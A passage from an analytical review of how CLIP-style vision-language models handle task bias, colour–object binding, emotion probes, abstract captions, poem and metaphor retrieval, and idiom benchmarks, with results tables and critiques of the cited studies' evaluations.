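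The 99 to 100% is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt only had to make one kind of label beat another, as when "standing" beats "building". It could do this by moving every image embedding towards action words in general, without any information about which action the picture shows. Menon and colleagues ran a more convincing test for objects, in which the competing labels were all of the same kind. On 17,000 held-out photographs, CLIP named the right object 20.5% of the time without a prompt, 27.5% with the learned vector and 37.3% with a learned border one pixel wide. A five-pixel border made CLIP choose the object label over the written word 97.7% of the time, but its accuracy on objects was only 20.8%. Steering CLIP towards the right kind of label can therefore improve its accuracy a good deal, but does not always do so.

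The visual prompt also acts inside the image encoder, changing which parts of the picture it attends to before it produces the embedding. The prompt's success shows that the frozen encoder can extract more about an object than it normally does, but doesn't show that the ordinary embedding already contains the extra information. Menon and colleagues warn that the unprompted embedding may lack what a task needs. If so, a better way of comparing embeddings could not supply the missing information, although the encoder would not need to be retrained.

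Sahu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a learned input for their abstraction prefixes. They also cite the 2024 version of this study for the claim that CLIP often does worse on domains far from its training data. The study is poor support for that claim because it used ordinary photographs and everyday labels, and didn't measure how far anything was from the training data.

Task bias could still matter for distant domains. The embedding of a doodle of a saxophone may mostly reflect that it is a doodle, and the embedding of a lonely street may mostly reflect the street rather than its loneliness. The poem test, however, doesn't make CLIP choose between a mood word and an object word, so a bias towards objects hurts only if it raises the scores of the wrong photographs, for example because they show something the poem mentions in passing. Menon and colleagues' method would work on sketches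 or paintings with known subjects and styles, and would show whether the bias is stronger there.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

The best evidence that CLIP can hold information and fail to use it comes from the narrower problem of matching colours to objects. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often fails to distinguish the right caption from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Researchers describe this as treating a text as a "bag of words", an unordered set. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) investigated whether the encoders fail to record which colour goes with which object, or whether that information is lost when their outputs are compared.

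The experiments used computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the two PUG datasets have animals in unusual colours or textures. In the original PUG:SPAR, the colour depends on whether the animal is on the left or the right, so a classifier could use position to predict colour. The researchers therefore made a new version, PUG:SPARE, without that pattern. First, they tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption over one with the colours swapped. Then they trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings of each encoder separately. One probe, for example, was trained to predict the colour of the cube, whatever else was in the scene.

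| Dataset | CLIP, right or swapped caption | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on text embeddings | Guessing, for the probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

CLIP scored close to the 0.50 expected from guessing when it compared images with text, while probes on either encoder's embeddings alone were nearly always right. With up to ten objects in a scene, the probes stayed above 0.8 on text embeddings but fell to about 0.6 on image embeddings.

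High probe accuracy alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Koishigarina and colleagues trained another pair of encoders to recognise only which colours were present, not which object had which colour, and probes still reached 0.66 on their image embeddings and 0.85 on their text embeddings. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), includes untrained encoders with random weights. Probes for whole objects, such as a red lion, reached 0.71 on those encoders' image embeddings and 0.60 on their text embeddings. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, but almost any large embedding keeps a fair amount of the information.

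A visual search test avoids this problem. Each scene contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to tell whether it also contains one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present can't answer this, because it includes red and sphere in both cases. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. CLIP's own comparison of images with captions stayed at chance, as did a classifier on an encoder with random weights.

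Koishigarina and colleagues then repaired the comparison without touching the encoders. They multiplied each text embedding by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding:

$$\text{score}(\text{image},\text{text})=f_{\text{image}}(\text{image})^{\top}\,A\,f_{\text{text}}(\text{text})$$

A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves CLIP unchanged. Training uses CLIP's contrastive loss, with swapped captions added as extra wrong answers. After training, the model scored the right caption above the swapped one for new pairs of objects 95% of the time on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 94% on PUG:SPARE. Both encoders had already represented the colours, but in ways that didn't match. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and text probes was 0.09 to 0.20 before training and 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards.

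The repair also helps with real photographs, though less. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.82 on a test of relations between objects, but only from 0.63 to 0.69 on a test of attributes. Training without the swapped captions did not improve accuracy on relations (0.59), so the matrix has to learn from examples of the mistake it should correct. The repaired model was slightly worse at naming single objects on ImageNet.

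Uselis and colleagues found a limit to this explanation. An embedding that simply added up its parts couldn't distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere, because both would have the same sum. CLIP's embeddings come close to such a sum. In one dataset, adding up the separate colours and animals accounted for up to 84% of the variation in text embeddings and 71% in image embeddings. The information about pairings is in the remainder. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its contents, then tested them on coloured objects that were missing from the training scenes. The predicted image embeddings usually showed the right colours and shapes, but showed the right pairings less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to store "red cube" and "blue cube" almost as separate facts, with no general rule for combining a colour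 with a shape.

The 95% and 20% figures are compatible because the two studies held out different things. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and Koishigarina and colleagues trained on about 154 of the 192 possible pairs of objects. A red cube beside a blue sphere might appear only in the test, but the matrix had almost certainly been trained on red cubes beside other objects. A linear repair may not work for a coloured object that was absent from training. This matters for poetry and metaphor, where unfamiliar combinations are common.

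However, models with two separate encoders can learn a general rule for matching colours to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small models of this kind from scratch on artificial scenes, and the models made these matches almost perfectly, even for combinations they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30 to 40% was enough. The main experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, so they are better evidence about the design and the loss than about how much web data CLIP would need.

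Failing to keep track of pairings could explain part of CLIP's trouble with the advertisements, where swapping the two concepts reverses the metaphor, but it can't explain CLIP's preference for literal pictures. CLIP picks a picture of a bird for "ruffle someone's feathers" because the picture shows feathers, and reordering the words wouldn't change that.

### Probes for emotion and figurative meaning

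A probe on CLIP's frozen embeddings would test this view for metaphors and idioms. One could learn a matrix like A from some of Yosef and colleagues' idioms and their figurative pictures, then check whether it ranks the figurative pictures above the literal ones for idioms it hasn't seen. If it did, the meaning would already be in the embeddings. A failure would be less conclusive, because the cause could be missing knowledge, too few examples, or information that a linear method can't reach. There seems to be no published test of this kind for CLIP.

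Emotion is the closest thing researchers have probed. In *On the use of Vision-Language models for Visual Sentiment Analysis*, Bustos, Civit and colleagues (2023) used WEBEmo, a set of 268,000 web images found by searching for 25 emotion words. They trained two small layers on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder and compared the result with zero-shot CLIP. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each gave when choosing between positive and negative, among six emotions, and among all 25.

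| Method | 2 categories | 6 categories | 25 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most common label | 54.3 | 29.0 | 11.4 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.5 | 39.0 | 11.3 |
| Small classifier on frozen CLIP | 80.0 | 56.4 | 40.7 |

With 25 emotions to choose from, zero-shot CLIP did no better than always giving the most common answer, but the classifier got 41% right using the same frozen encoder. The image embeddings therefore contain much more information about emotion than CLIP uses when it compares them with emotion words.

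Some of the gain probably comes from learning patterns specific to the training dataset. The classifier learns how common each label is, and Bustos and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate confident standing men with optimism. But much of the gain carried over to other datasets. The classifier beat zero-shot CLIP by 6 to 11 percentage points at telling positive from negative pictures on three smaller datasets it hadn't trained on. On a fourth, FI, zero-shot CLIP was slightly better (84.5% against 83.1%). Bustos and colleagues suggest that FI's natural scenes are more like CLIP's training images, while WEBEmo has more posed people and symbols. If so, CLIP's own comparison may work well on familiar material and lose more of the embedding's information on unfamiliar material, as we would expect for distant domains if this view is right. The evidence for this is weak because it comes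 from only one dataset.

Another of their experiments connects this view with the one about literal captions. They trained a second version that still compares images with sentences but adds two layers after the image encoder. Training it on sentences such as "a photo that seems to express contentment" raised its accuracy on the 25 emotions to 33.7%, while training it on only literal descriptions of the same images left accuracy at 11.4%. Literal captions didn't train the added layers to use the emotional information, even though the frozen embeddings already contained it.

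*Representation Engineering* (2023) reports a smaller test using pictures of a cartoon character. For each of six emotions, the test used a direction inside a frozen CLIP model that separates that emotion from a neutral expression. These directions classified new pictures correctly 61 to 74% of the time. The figures are for the best of 12 layers on 128 test images, so the lower ones are weak evidence. Recognising a visible expression such as a smile is also very different from recognising that an empty chair suggests grief.

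Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to that kind of suggestion in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words that have a conventional picture, such as "angry" and "chemistry". They then approximated the layers of CLIP's image encoder with simpler components that respond to recognisable things, and traced which of these contributed to the abstract word. Components for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by those for objects and finally those for the abstract concept. For example, CLIP connected an icon of a face and flames to "angry" partly through components for fire. Interfering with the intermediate components confirmed that the model depended on them. CLIP processed icons with writing on them through a separate route.

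CLIP represents some abstract ideas, at least where a familiar object stands for them. Ding and colleagues left out words like "truth" that are hard to picture, and they note that earlier studies found only weak and unstable structure in how such models represent images of abstract nouns. Their result also means that a future classifier probing CLIP for "angry" could score well just by detecting fire, so the test pictures would need to show the same objects with different meanings.

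The text encoder needs a probe as well, since CLIP can't match a metaphor to a picture if the encoder represents only the literal meaning. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) demonstrates a possible method on a language model rather than CLIP. In the model's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a single direction for how concrete a noun is separated figurative from literal uses with over 95% of the performance of a full classifier. The same method would show whether CLIP's text encoder represents the vulture in "Thought is a vulture" as figurative, but not whether it represents what the vulture means.

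## Whether training on abstract captions helps with poems and metaphors

If CLIP does badly on poems because captions rarely mention what a picture evokes, captions that do mention it should help. Sahu and colleagues tested this by using language models to write 1.67 million new captions for the photographs in COCO and training a small addition to an OpenCLIP model on them. The model's scores on poems rose slightly. The metaphor results are harder to interpret, and on one of the two metaphor tests the model probably did no better than chance before or after the training.

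### From ball to journey

The captions come in five degrees of abstraction, an idea Sahu and colleagues took from S. I. Hayakawa's "ladder of abstraction" in linguistics. Each caption replaces a concrete word in the original. The table shows the replacement for "ball" at each degree and two human ratings of the captions.

| Degree | Type of replacement | "Ball" becomes | Average abstraction rank | Rated accurate (%) |
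| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original caption | None | ball | 1.47 | Not rated |
| 1 | Near synonym | sphere | 2.69 | 90.1 |
| 2 | Slightly broader category | toy | 3.39 | 86.8 |
| 3 | Linked through the situation | game | 4.03 | 93.2 |
| 4 | Related theme | competition | 4.50 | 76.9 |
| 5 | Highly abstract or metaphorical | journey | 4.98 | 92.4 |

The captions take three steps to make. First, Molmo, an open vision-language model, writes a detailed description of the photograph. GPT-4o-mini then gets this description and the concrete nouns, verbs and adjectives from the original caption, but not the photograph. It suggests three replacements for each word at each degree. The replacements have to suit the mood of the scene and make sense in the original caption. Finally, Molmo gets the photograph again and writes a caption of fewer than ten words that includes the replacement.

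The second step uses the description, so a tree in a courtyard and a Christmas tree get different associations (the Christmas tree gets "celebration", for example). Among photographs that share a word, 59% of the associations at degree 1 and 80% at degree 5 belonged to only one photograph. Some of this variety may be chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question, and there are more loose associations to choose from than near synonyms.

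At degree 5, "A small white sailboat in open water heading toward shore" became "Freedom on the water: A sailboat glides through vast expanse." Another caption, about a surfer about to hit a wave, became one about a surfer who "rides time". Most of the printed examples still name the main object, so a model can match them to their photographs largely by recognising the sailboat or the surfer. One exception is the caption for an old bus by the roadside, which became "A journey begins in this town's serene landscape."

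Five native English speakers checked samples of the captions. To check the degrees of abstraction, they ranked six captions of the same photograph from most literal (1) to most abstract (6). The average ranks rose in the intended order, but those for degrees 4 and 5 were less than half a place apart, and agreement between annotators was only fair.

Annotators rated each caption's accuracy from 1 to 4, and Sahu and colleagues counted a 3 or 4 as accurate. The instructions in their preprint told annotators to give full marks to a vague or abstract caption if it contained no mistakes. By that standard, the caption about a journey and a serene landscape would pass for almost any photograph of a quiet town. The ratings therefore show that the captions seldom contradict the photographs, but they don't show that the captions name what the photographs evoke.

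### A small addition to a frozen model

Sahu and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 OpenCLIP model trained on the English part of LAION-5B. They left its weights unchanged and trained a separate "prefix" for each degree. Each prefix is a set of learned input vectors, like the visual prompts of Menon and colleagues. Training used CLIP's usual contrastive loss and took about three hours on one graphics card.

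The paper describes the result as a fine-tuned visual encoder, so the prefixes presumably enter with the image patches. If so, training changes the model's embeddings of photographs but not its embeddings of poems.

A prefix also has little room for new knowledge. Each vector in this encoder has 768 numbers, so even a hundred vectors would add less than 0.1% to the roughly 86 million weights that stay frozen. Training a prefix can change what the encoder extracts from a photograph but can't add much that the encoder didn't already represent in some form.

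### Whether preferring a literal caption is an error

Sahu and colleagues also compared the original OpenCLIP's scores for the old and new captions. The more abstract the new caption was, the more often the model scored the old one higher. At degree 5, it did so 80% of the time. They interpret this as a strong preference for literal over creative captions.

The preference is real, but a good matching model should have it too. Under the contrastive loss, the best possible similarity between an image i and a text t is

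$$s^{*}(i,t)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)}+c$$

where P(t | i) is the probability of finding the text with this image, P(t) is the probability of finding it with any image, and c is a constant. Suppose a literal caption about a surfer suits one photograph in 1,000, while a caption about a journey suits one in 20, and that each caption is equally likely to appear with any photograph it suits. For a photograph that both captions suit, the ratio is 1,000 for the literal caption and 20 for the abstract one. With γ at 100, the ideal similarity is about 0.04 higher for the literal caption, because it says more about which photograph this is.

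We also have no human score to compare with the 80%, because the annotators ranked captions by how abstract they were and were not asked which one best matched the photograph. Many people would probably choose the literal caption.

Sahu and colleagues also compared the degree 5 captions with false captions from the FOIL dataset, and this result is more of a problem for CLIP. FOIL replaces one object in a correct caption with a related object that isn't in the picture, such as a car with a bus. OpenCLIP scored the false captions above the degree 5 captions about half the time, whereas a person asked which caption is true would reject the false one.

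However, CLIP's similarity score doesn't measure whether a caption is true. A caption with one wrong word may still describe the rest of the scene correctly and identify the photograph better than a vague one. Even with plain wording, OpenCLIP scored the original caption above the false one only about 80% of the time. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the model can't distinguish abstraction from hallucination. But the result shows only that neither kind of caption usually scores higher, and a classifier trained on the embeddings might still separate them. They report this test only for the original model, so it is unclear whether the prefixes help.

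People who judge illustrations of poems also care about literal content. In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four image generators illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems and collected 1,527 ratings of the pictures. A picture's overall impression correlated most strongly with how well it showed the poem's central image and meaning (0.67), followed by how well it conveyed the emotion (0.58). The correlation with artistic style was much weaker (0.28).

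It is therefore reasonable to reward a literal match, as long as that isn't all that is rewarded. One picture in the study illustrates a traveller's loneliness on a river at night. It got full marks for showing the scene but only 0.33 out of 1 for emotion, because the figure is small and turned away from the viewer. Hu and colleagues argue that CLIPScore gives such pictures high scores, and report that it failed to distinguish the best of the four generators from the worst.

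### Finding the photograph for a poem

The poem test uses MultiM-Poem, a dataset from *Beyond Narrative Description* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2018). Liu, Fu and colleagues collected 34,847 pairs from Flickr groups that use pictures to illustrate poems. Five assessors majoring in English literature then removed the pairs in which the picture didn't seem to inspire the poem, leaving 8,292. The photograph counted as correct is therefore one that a Flickr user had put with the poem. Poetry websites supplied a separate collection of poems without pictures, although Sahu and colleagues say that English majors paired poems from those websites with the images.

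The poems average about 41 words, several times the length of a web caption. CLIP's text encoder probably can't use text that long well, and adding a prefix on the image side wouldn't change that.

The table shows how often OpenCLIP ranked the right photograph first, in the top five and so on, in percent, and its average rank.

| Prefix | First | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
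| None | 15.1 | 30.9 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 70.5 |
| Degree 1 | 14.5 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 49.8 | 72.4 |
| Degree 2 | 14.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 48.8 | 72.4 |
| Degree 3 | 14.9 | 31.1 | 39.4 | 49.1 | 72.4 |
| Degree 4 | 15.9 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 69.0 |
| Degree 5 | 16.2 | 33.4 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 67.6 |

Sahu and colleagues don't say how many photographs were in the list. It may have been all 8,292 or only the 1,500 or so that Liu and colleagues set aside for evaluation. Even with the shorter list, random guessing would rank the right photograph first 0.07% of the time and give an average rank of about 750, so OpenCLIP was far better than guessing even before it was trained on abstract captions.

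The degree 5 prefix put the right photograph first for an extra 1.2% of the poems. That is about 99 poems if the test used the whole dataset, but 18 if it used 1,500, and a gain of 18 could more easily be luck. The improvements in average rank at degrees 4 and 5 are statistically significant at the 5% level. However, there were five prefixes to test, and each one's results seem to come from a single training run.

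The pattern across the degrees is more convincing than any single gain. All five prefixes come from the same photographs, caption-writing models and training method, yet only the two most abstract ones helped, so additional training on COCO photographs can't explain the gains. The study has no model trained on COCO's original captions, but the degree 1 prefix is a partial substitute because near synonyms are fairly literal. Average rank fell from 72.4 at degree 1 to 67.6 at degree 5, which is the study's best evidence that abstract wording itself makes a difference, although a small one.

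Even with the best prefix, CLIP ranks the right photograph outside the top 20 for nearly half of the poems. This makes CLIP look worse than it is, because other photographs may suit a poem almost as well. Liu and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a poem was to a picture. The original pairs averaged 7.22, and poems that their retrieval model picked from a larger collection averaged 6.32. They didn't include random poems, so it's hard to know how low a clearly bad match would score.

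Hu and colleagues give a rough idea of how well people match pictures to poems. Their annotators saw a generated picture and four similar poems, and had to choose the poem it illustrated. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People would surely make many more errors with hundreds or thousands of candidates, so a perfect score on MultiM-Poem isn't a realistic target.

Liu and colleagues had already found that training on poetic words can help. Their retrieval model combined three image networks, one each for objects, scenes and sentiments. When they trained these networks to predict common words from the poems paired with the pictures, the average relevance of the retrieved poems rose from 5.82 to 6.32. They used real pairs of pictures and poems, which is more direct than training on abstract captions of unrelated photographs. *AI Ekphrasis* also uses MultiM-Poem,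 but it adds attention layers to CLIP that process the image and the poem together, and doesn't test whether abstract captions help.

### Matching metaphors with pictures

The metaphor tests use HAIVMet, a dataset of 1,540 metaphors and 6,476 pictures introduced in *I Spy a Metaphor* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-3 turned each metaphor into a description of a scene that showed both its implied meaning and the objects it names. For "My bedroom is a pig sty", the scene was a bedroom full of clothes and garbage with a pig in the middle. Experts on figurative language edited 29% of the descriptions, and DALL·E 2 drew the scenes. The experts then discarded pictures with missing or misplaced objects.

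In one test, OpenCLIP ranks a list of metaphors for a given picture. In the other, it chooses between two pictures for a given metaphor. The picture that counts as correct was made from a scene description, while DALL·E 2 made the other from the metaphor alone.

| Prefix | Average rank of the right metaphor | Correct picture chosen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,288.9 | 43 |
| Degree 1 | 3,262.6 | 59 |
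| Degree 2 | 3,266.4 | 47 |
| Degree 3 | 3,264.2 | 54 |
| Degree 4 | 3,253.4 | 49 |
| Degree 5 | 3,244.5 | 50 |

Sahu and colleagues also don't state how long the list of metaphors was. It can't have been 1,540, because the average ranks they report are higher than that. Most likely, it had one entry for each of the 6,476 pictures, with each metaphor repeated about four times. Guessing would then give an average rank of 3,238.5, slightly better than any of the results. With 6,476 pictures, the average from guessing would typically vary by about 23 places, so 3,244.5 is indistinguishable from guessing. The improvement they report as significant would therefore have taken the model from slightly worse than guessing to about the same as guessing.

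CLIP is probably not this bad at the task. The experts kept only pictures that show the metaphor's objects, so the picture for "Her eyes were like peonies" has a face with peonies for eyes, and CLIP should be able to match the flowers with the word. In Akula and colleagues' test on advertisements, CLIP picked the right statement out of 50 more than three quarters of the time.

A mistake in the evaluation, such as pairing pictures with the wrong metaphors, seems more likely to explain the results than similar metaphors in the list. Some are close in meaning, such as "A mouth explosion" and "Its a party in your mouth", which makes it harder to rank the right one first but wouldn't push the average rank down to the middle of the list. The list may also have been much longer than 6,476, in which case the results are better than guessing. HAIVMet is public, so repeating the test would be easy.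 Until someone does, the results provide almost no evidence about abstract captions.

The largest gain in the study was on choosing between two pictures, where accuracy rose from 43% to 59% with the least abstract prefix. With the most abstract prefix, the model did no better than guessing. Sahu and colleagues note that this pattern differs from the trend on poems.

The unexpected order may arise because the "literal" pictures are often less literal than the correct ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that DALL·E 2, given only the sentence about the pig sty, drew mostly pink bedrooms, sometimes with a toy pig in the corner. For "Books are the mirror to the soul", it drew books without a mirror. The correct pictures contain all the named objects, so matching words with objects should lead CLIP to the right picture here, although it led to the wrong one in Yosef and colleagues' idiom test.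 A prefix trained on near synonyms might therefore help most. This is a guess, but it explains the order at least as well as the idea that these pictures are further from CLIP's training data.

The wrong pictures also have an advantage because of how they were made. DALL·E 2 generates pictures from CLIP embeddings, so a picture made directly from a metaphor is likely to have a high CLIP similarity to that metaphor. Some of these pictures also contain garbled lettering that resembles the metaphor's words, and CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain matching text. Either effect could explain why the original model scored below 50%.

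The test may also be very small. Chakrabarty and colleagues report making pictures directly from the metaphor for only 100 metaphors. If the test used those, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and both 43% and 59% are within two standard errors of guessing. Sahu and colleagues also don't mark the rise from 43% to 50% at degree 5 as significant. With all 1,540 metaphors it would have to be, however the individual answers were distributed, which suggests that the test used fewer.

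Artists don't always prefer the kind of picture counted as correct, either. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked three professional artists to rank five pictures for each of the 100 metaphors. The picture made from an unedited scene description came first 44.6% of the time, and the one DALL·E 2 made from the metaphor alone came first 24% of the time. Expert editing and filtering improved the final HAIVMet pictures, but some of the wrong answers in this test are probably good illustrations.

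Training on HAIVMet itself can have a bigger effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a different model, OFA, on judging whether a picture implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Training on pictures for 708 of the metaphors raised its accuracy on other metaphors from 27.8% to 51.2%. Part of that gain may come from adapting to DALL·E 2's pictures and to the way the sentences were written.

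### Abstract captions compared with literal ones

The new captions are about as short as COCO's original ones, so Sahu and colleagues' study tests the effect of how literal captions are, not how long they are. Length may matter less for poems. Hu and colleagues found almost no relation between a poem's length and how well image generators illustrated it (−0.08). The hardest poems to illustrate were built on historical allusions or abstract emotions.

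The study also doesn't show whether the problem is that captions are too literal or that CLIP reads out the wrong information. If a frozen encoder gets better at poems when a few vectors are added, it probably already represented some of the relevant information. The two explanations could both be right, since abstract captions may train the added vectors to extract that information. In Bustos and colleagues' experiments on emotion, training on captions that named emotions taught the added layers to use such information, but training on literal captions didn't.

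A small gain from a prefix also doesn't mean that abstract captions would have a small effect in pre-training, when all the weights can change. The captions may have limited the gain. A caption that suits many photographs, much like the web caption "Front Cover", provides little information for the contrastive loss to match it to the right one.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know in advance which degree of abstraction, and therefore which prefix, suits a new task. With degree 5, results would have improved slightly on poems and reached chance on the choice between pictures. Degree 1 would have improved results on the choice between pictures but made them slightly worse on poems.

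No one seems to have published a replication. In the closest later study, *Lenses*, Alomari, Asgarov and Thomas (2026) used a vision-language model to write 732,405 captions for 105,669 web images and artworks. Each caption is literal, figurative, abstract, emotional or about the background. They trained BGE-VL-MLLM, a retrieval model based on a language model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, and the other, also called Lenses, gives an image separate embeddings for the different kinds of caption. The table shows the percentage of captions for which each model ranked the right image first. With 5,500 test images, guessing would give 0.02%.

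| Model | Literal | Figurative | Abstract | Background | Emotional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 39.9 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 48.9 | 12.8 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| BGE-VL-MLLM | 72.3 | 36.5 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 26.8 |
| BGE-VL-MLLM, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 55.5 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 46.6 |
| Lenses | 81.9 | 62.7 | 51.7 | 48.7 | 51.8 |

CLIP and OpenCLIP do three to seven times better on literal captions than on the other kinds. Some of that gap is unavoidable because an abstract caption can suit many images, and there is no human score for comparison. But CLIP does as badly on background captions as on abstract ones, even though background captions can describe visible things, such as the weathered bricks around a mural. CLIP therefore seems to have trouble with whatever captions don't usually mention, including things that are visible in the image.

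Fine-tuning nearly doubled BGE-VL-MLLM's score on abstract captions. But a single model wrote both the training and test captions, so part of this gain may come from learning that model's style. A test on ArtEmis, a dataset in which people describe how paintings make them feel, avoids this problem. Given one of these descriptions, CLIP ranked the right painting first 3.8% of the time, OpenCLIP 3.5%, and the Lenses model 13.4%.

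Alomari and colleagues also trained separate versions on only literal or only emotional captions, a comparison that Sahu and colleagues did not make. On ArtEmis, the version trained on literal captions scored 13.5%, and the one trained on emotional captions scored 12.7%. With the painting as the query and the descriptions as candidates, the scores were 17.3% and 16.3%. So training on emotional captions was no better than training on literal ones, even for matching text about emotions.

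Much of the gain over CLIP may come from the larger model or from training on art, since ArtEmis and part of the Lenses training data both draw on WikiArt, an online collection. The "literal" captions also include some metaphors. In one, a mural of fruit is "a tapestry" and each slice is "a brushstroke of summer", so even the version trained only on literal captions was probably trained on a fair number of metaphors.

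## What labelled examples and rewritten queries add

Sahu and colleagues trained their prefixes on everyday photographs with reworded captions. A more direct approach is to train on the kind of material CLIP fails on, such as idioms paired with human-labelled pictures. Yosef and colleagues did this after their zero-shot tests, and accuracy on idioms rose from 16% to 58%.

### A classifier for figurative pictures

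A small classifier was trained to predict whether a picture was figurative. Its input was the text embedding of an idiom joined end to end with the image embedding of the picture, both from CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. The training set had 4,790 pictures and shared no pictures or idioms with the test. In the test, the picture with the highest score was taken as the answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with four candidate pictures, including literal distractors. The scores after training are averages over five runs. Some correct pictures show only the phrase's figurative meaning, and others also show its literal meaning.

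| Text given | Right picture | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idiom alone | Purely figurative | 5 | 46 |
| Idiom alone | Figurative and literal | 36 | 41 |
| Idiom and definition | Purely figurative | 16 | 58 |
| Idiom and definition | Figurative and literal | 41 | 49 |

Majority votes among people were right on 97% of the purely figurative pictures and 90% of the others.

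The classifier learned to reject literal pictures. When the text included the definition, partly literal pictures made up 96% of CLIP's wrong answers before training and 41% afterwards. With one or two literal distractors per question, random errors would fall on a literal picture 33 to 67% of the time, so the preference for literal pictures had more or less disappeared.

It is less clear that the classifier learned anything about what the idioms mean. Suppose that it is a single linear layer. With t for the text embedding and v for the image embedding, its score is

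$$\text{score}=w_{\text{text}}\cdot t+w_{\text{image}}\cdot v+b$$

All four candidates come with the same idiom, so the first term is the same for each and the ranking depends only on the pictures. Such a classifier could learn what figurative pictures generally look like, perhaps that they tend to show people in some situation, but not which picture fits the idiom. If it discarded every literal distractor and guessed among the rest, it would score 33 to 50%, a range that includes the 46% for idioms alone.

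The 58% is above it, so the classifier probably used the definitions, which a single linear layer couldn't do. Yosef and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embedding of an idiom may already encode its definition. Their classifier is the closest thing to a probe for this, but they would need to compare it with one that is given only the pictures.

### Five pictures and two meanings

A test can make this shortcut useless by asking for the literal picture half the time. AdMIRe (Advancing Multimodal Idiomaticity Representation), a competition for research teams, does this. Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues (2025) describe its first edition in *SemEval-2025 Task 1*. A system reads a sentence containing a phrase and ranks five pictures by how well they fit the phrase's meaning in that sentence. For "bad apple", the pictures show three children by a wall, a boy at a table, a sack of apples, a rotting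 apple and half a peach. The children should come first if the sentence is about a person, and the rotting apple if it is about fruit. Random guessing puts the right picture first 20% of the time.

The task isn't trivial for people. Twelve fluent English speakers ranked the pictures for phrases whose idiomatic meaning they said they knew. On average they put the right picture first 71% of the time, and the best did so 86% of the time.

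In *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether EVA-CLIP-18B, one of the largest CLIP-type models, ranks literal or idiomatic pictures higher when given a phrase without a sentence around it. In English, it ranked the literal picture first 90% of the time and the idiomatic one 6%. Neither choice is wrong without a sentence, but the result shows that a much larger model can have the same literal tendency. In Turkish, it ranked the literal picture first only 23% of the time, which is close to chance, so the model probably works poorly in Turkish.

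The best systems in 2025 did about as well as people. Three of them got 14 of the 15 English test items right. On a larger set of 100 phrases, they scored 72 to 83%. All relied on large language models, vision-language models or both, and usually combined several models or prompts. Small test sets made some other systems look better than they were. One team got all 13 Portuguese test items right but only 45% of the larger Portuguese set, and Pickard and colleagues suspect that some systems had overfitted to the training data.

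The 2026 edition covered 15 languages, left English out of the test, and provided training examples only in English and Brazilian Portuguese. *MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) reports the results separately for literal and idiomatic sentences. For four of the eight systems that used pictures, the table shows the percentage of items where the system ranked the right picture first, averaged over the languages.

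| System | Main components | Literal sentences | Idiomatic sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITUNLP (winner) | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 55 |
| DCSN-NLP | Language model and three CLIP models | 62 | 46 |
| PolyFrame | SigLIP2 and a text encoder | 57 | 16 |
| VisAffect | Network trained on top of a CLIP-type model | 13 | 47 |

Even the winner scored 12 points lower on idiomatic sentences than on literal ones. VisAffect did worse on literal sentences, scoring below the 20% expected from guessing. It probably tended to choose figurative pictures regardless of the sentence's meaning. On a test with only idiomatic sentences, VisAffect would have seemed to understand idioms better than DCSN-NLP.

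### Replacing an idiom with its plain meaning

PolyFrame is designed to avoid interpreting idioms literally, without retraining the encoders (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026, *PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2*). It first predicts whether the sentence uses the phrase literally or idiomatically. If the use is idiomatic, it replaces the phrase with a plain paraphrase, then compares the new sentence with the pictures.

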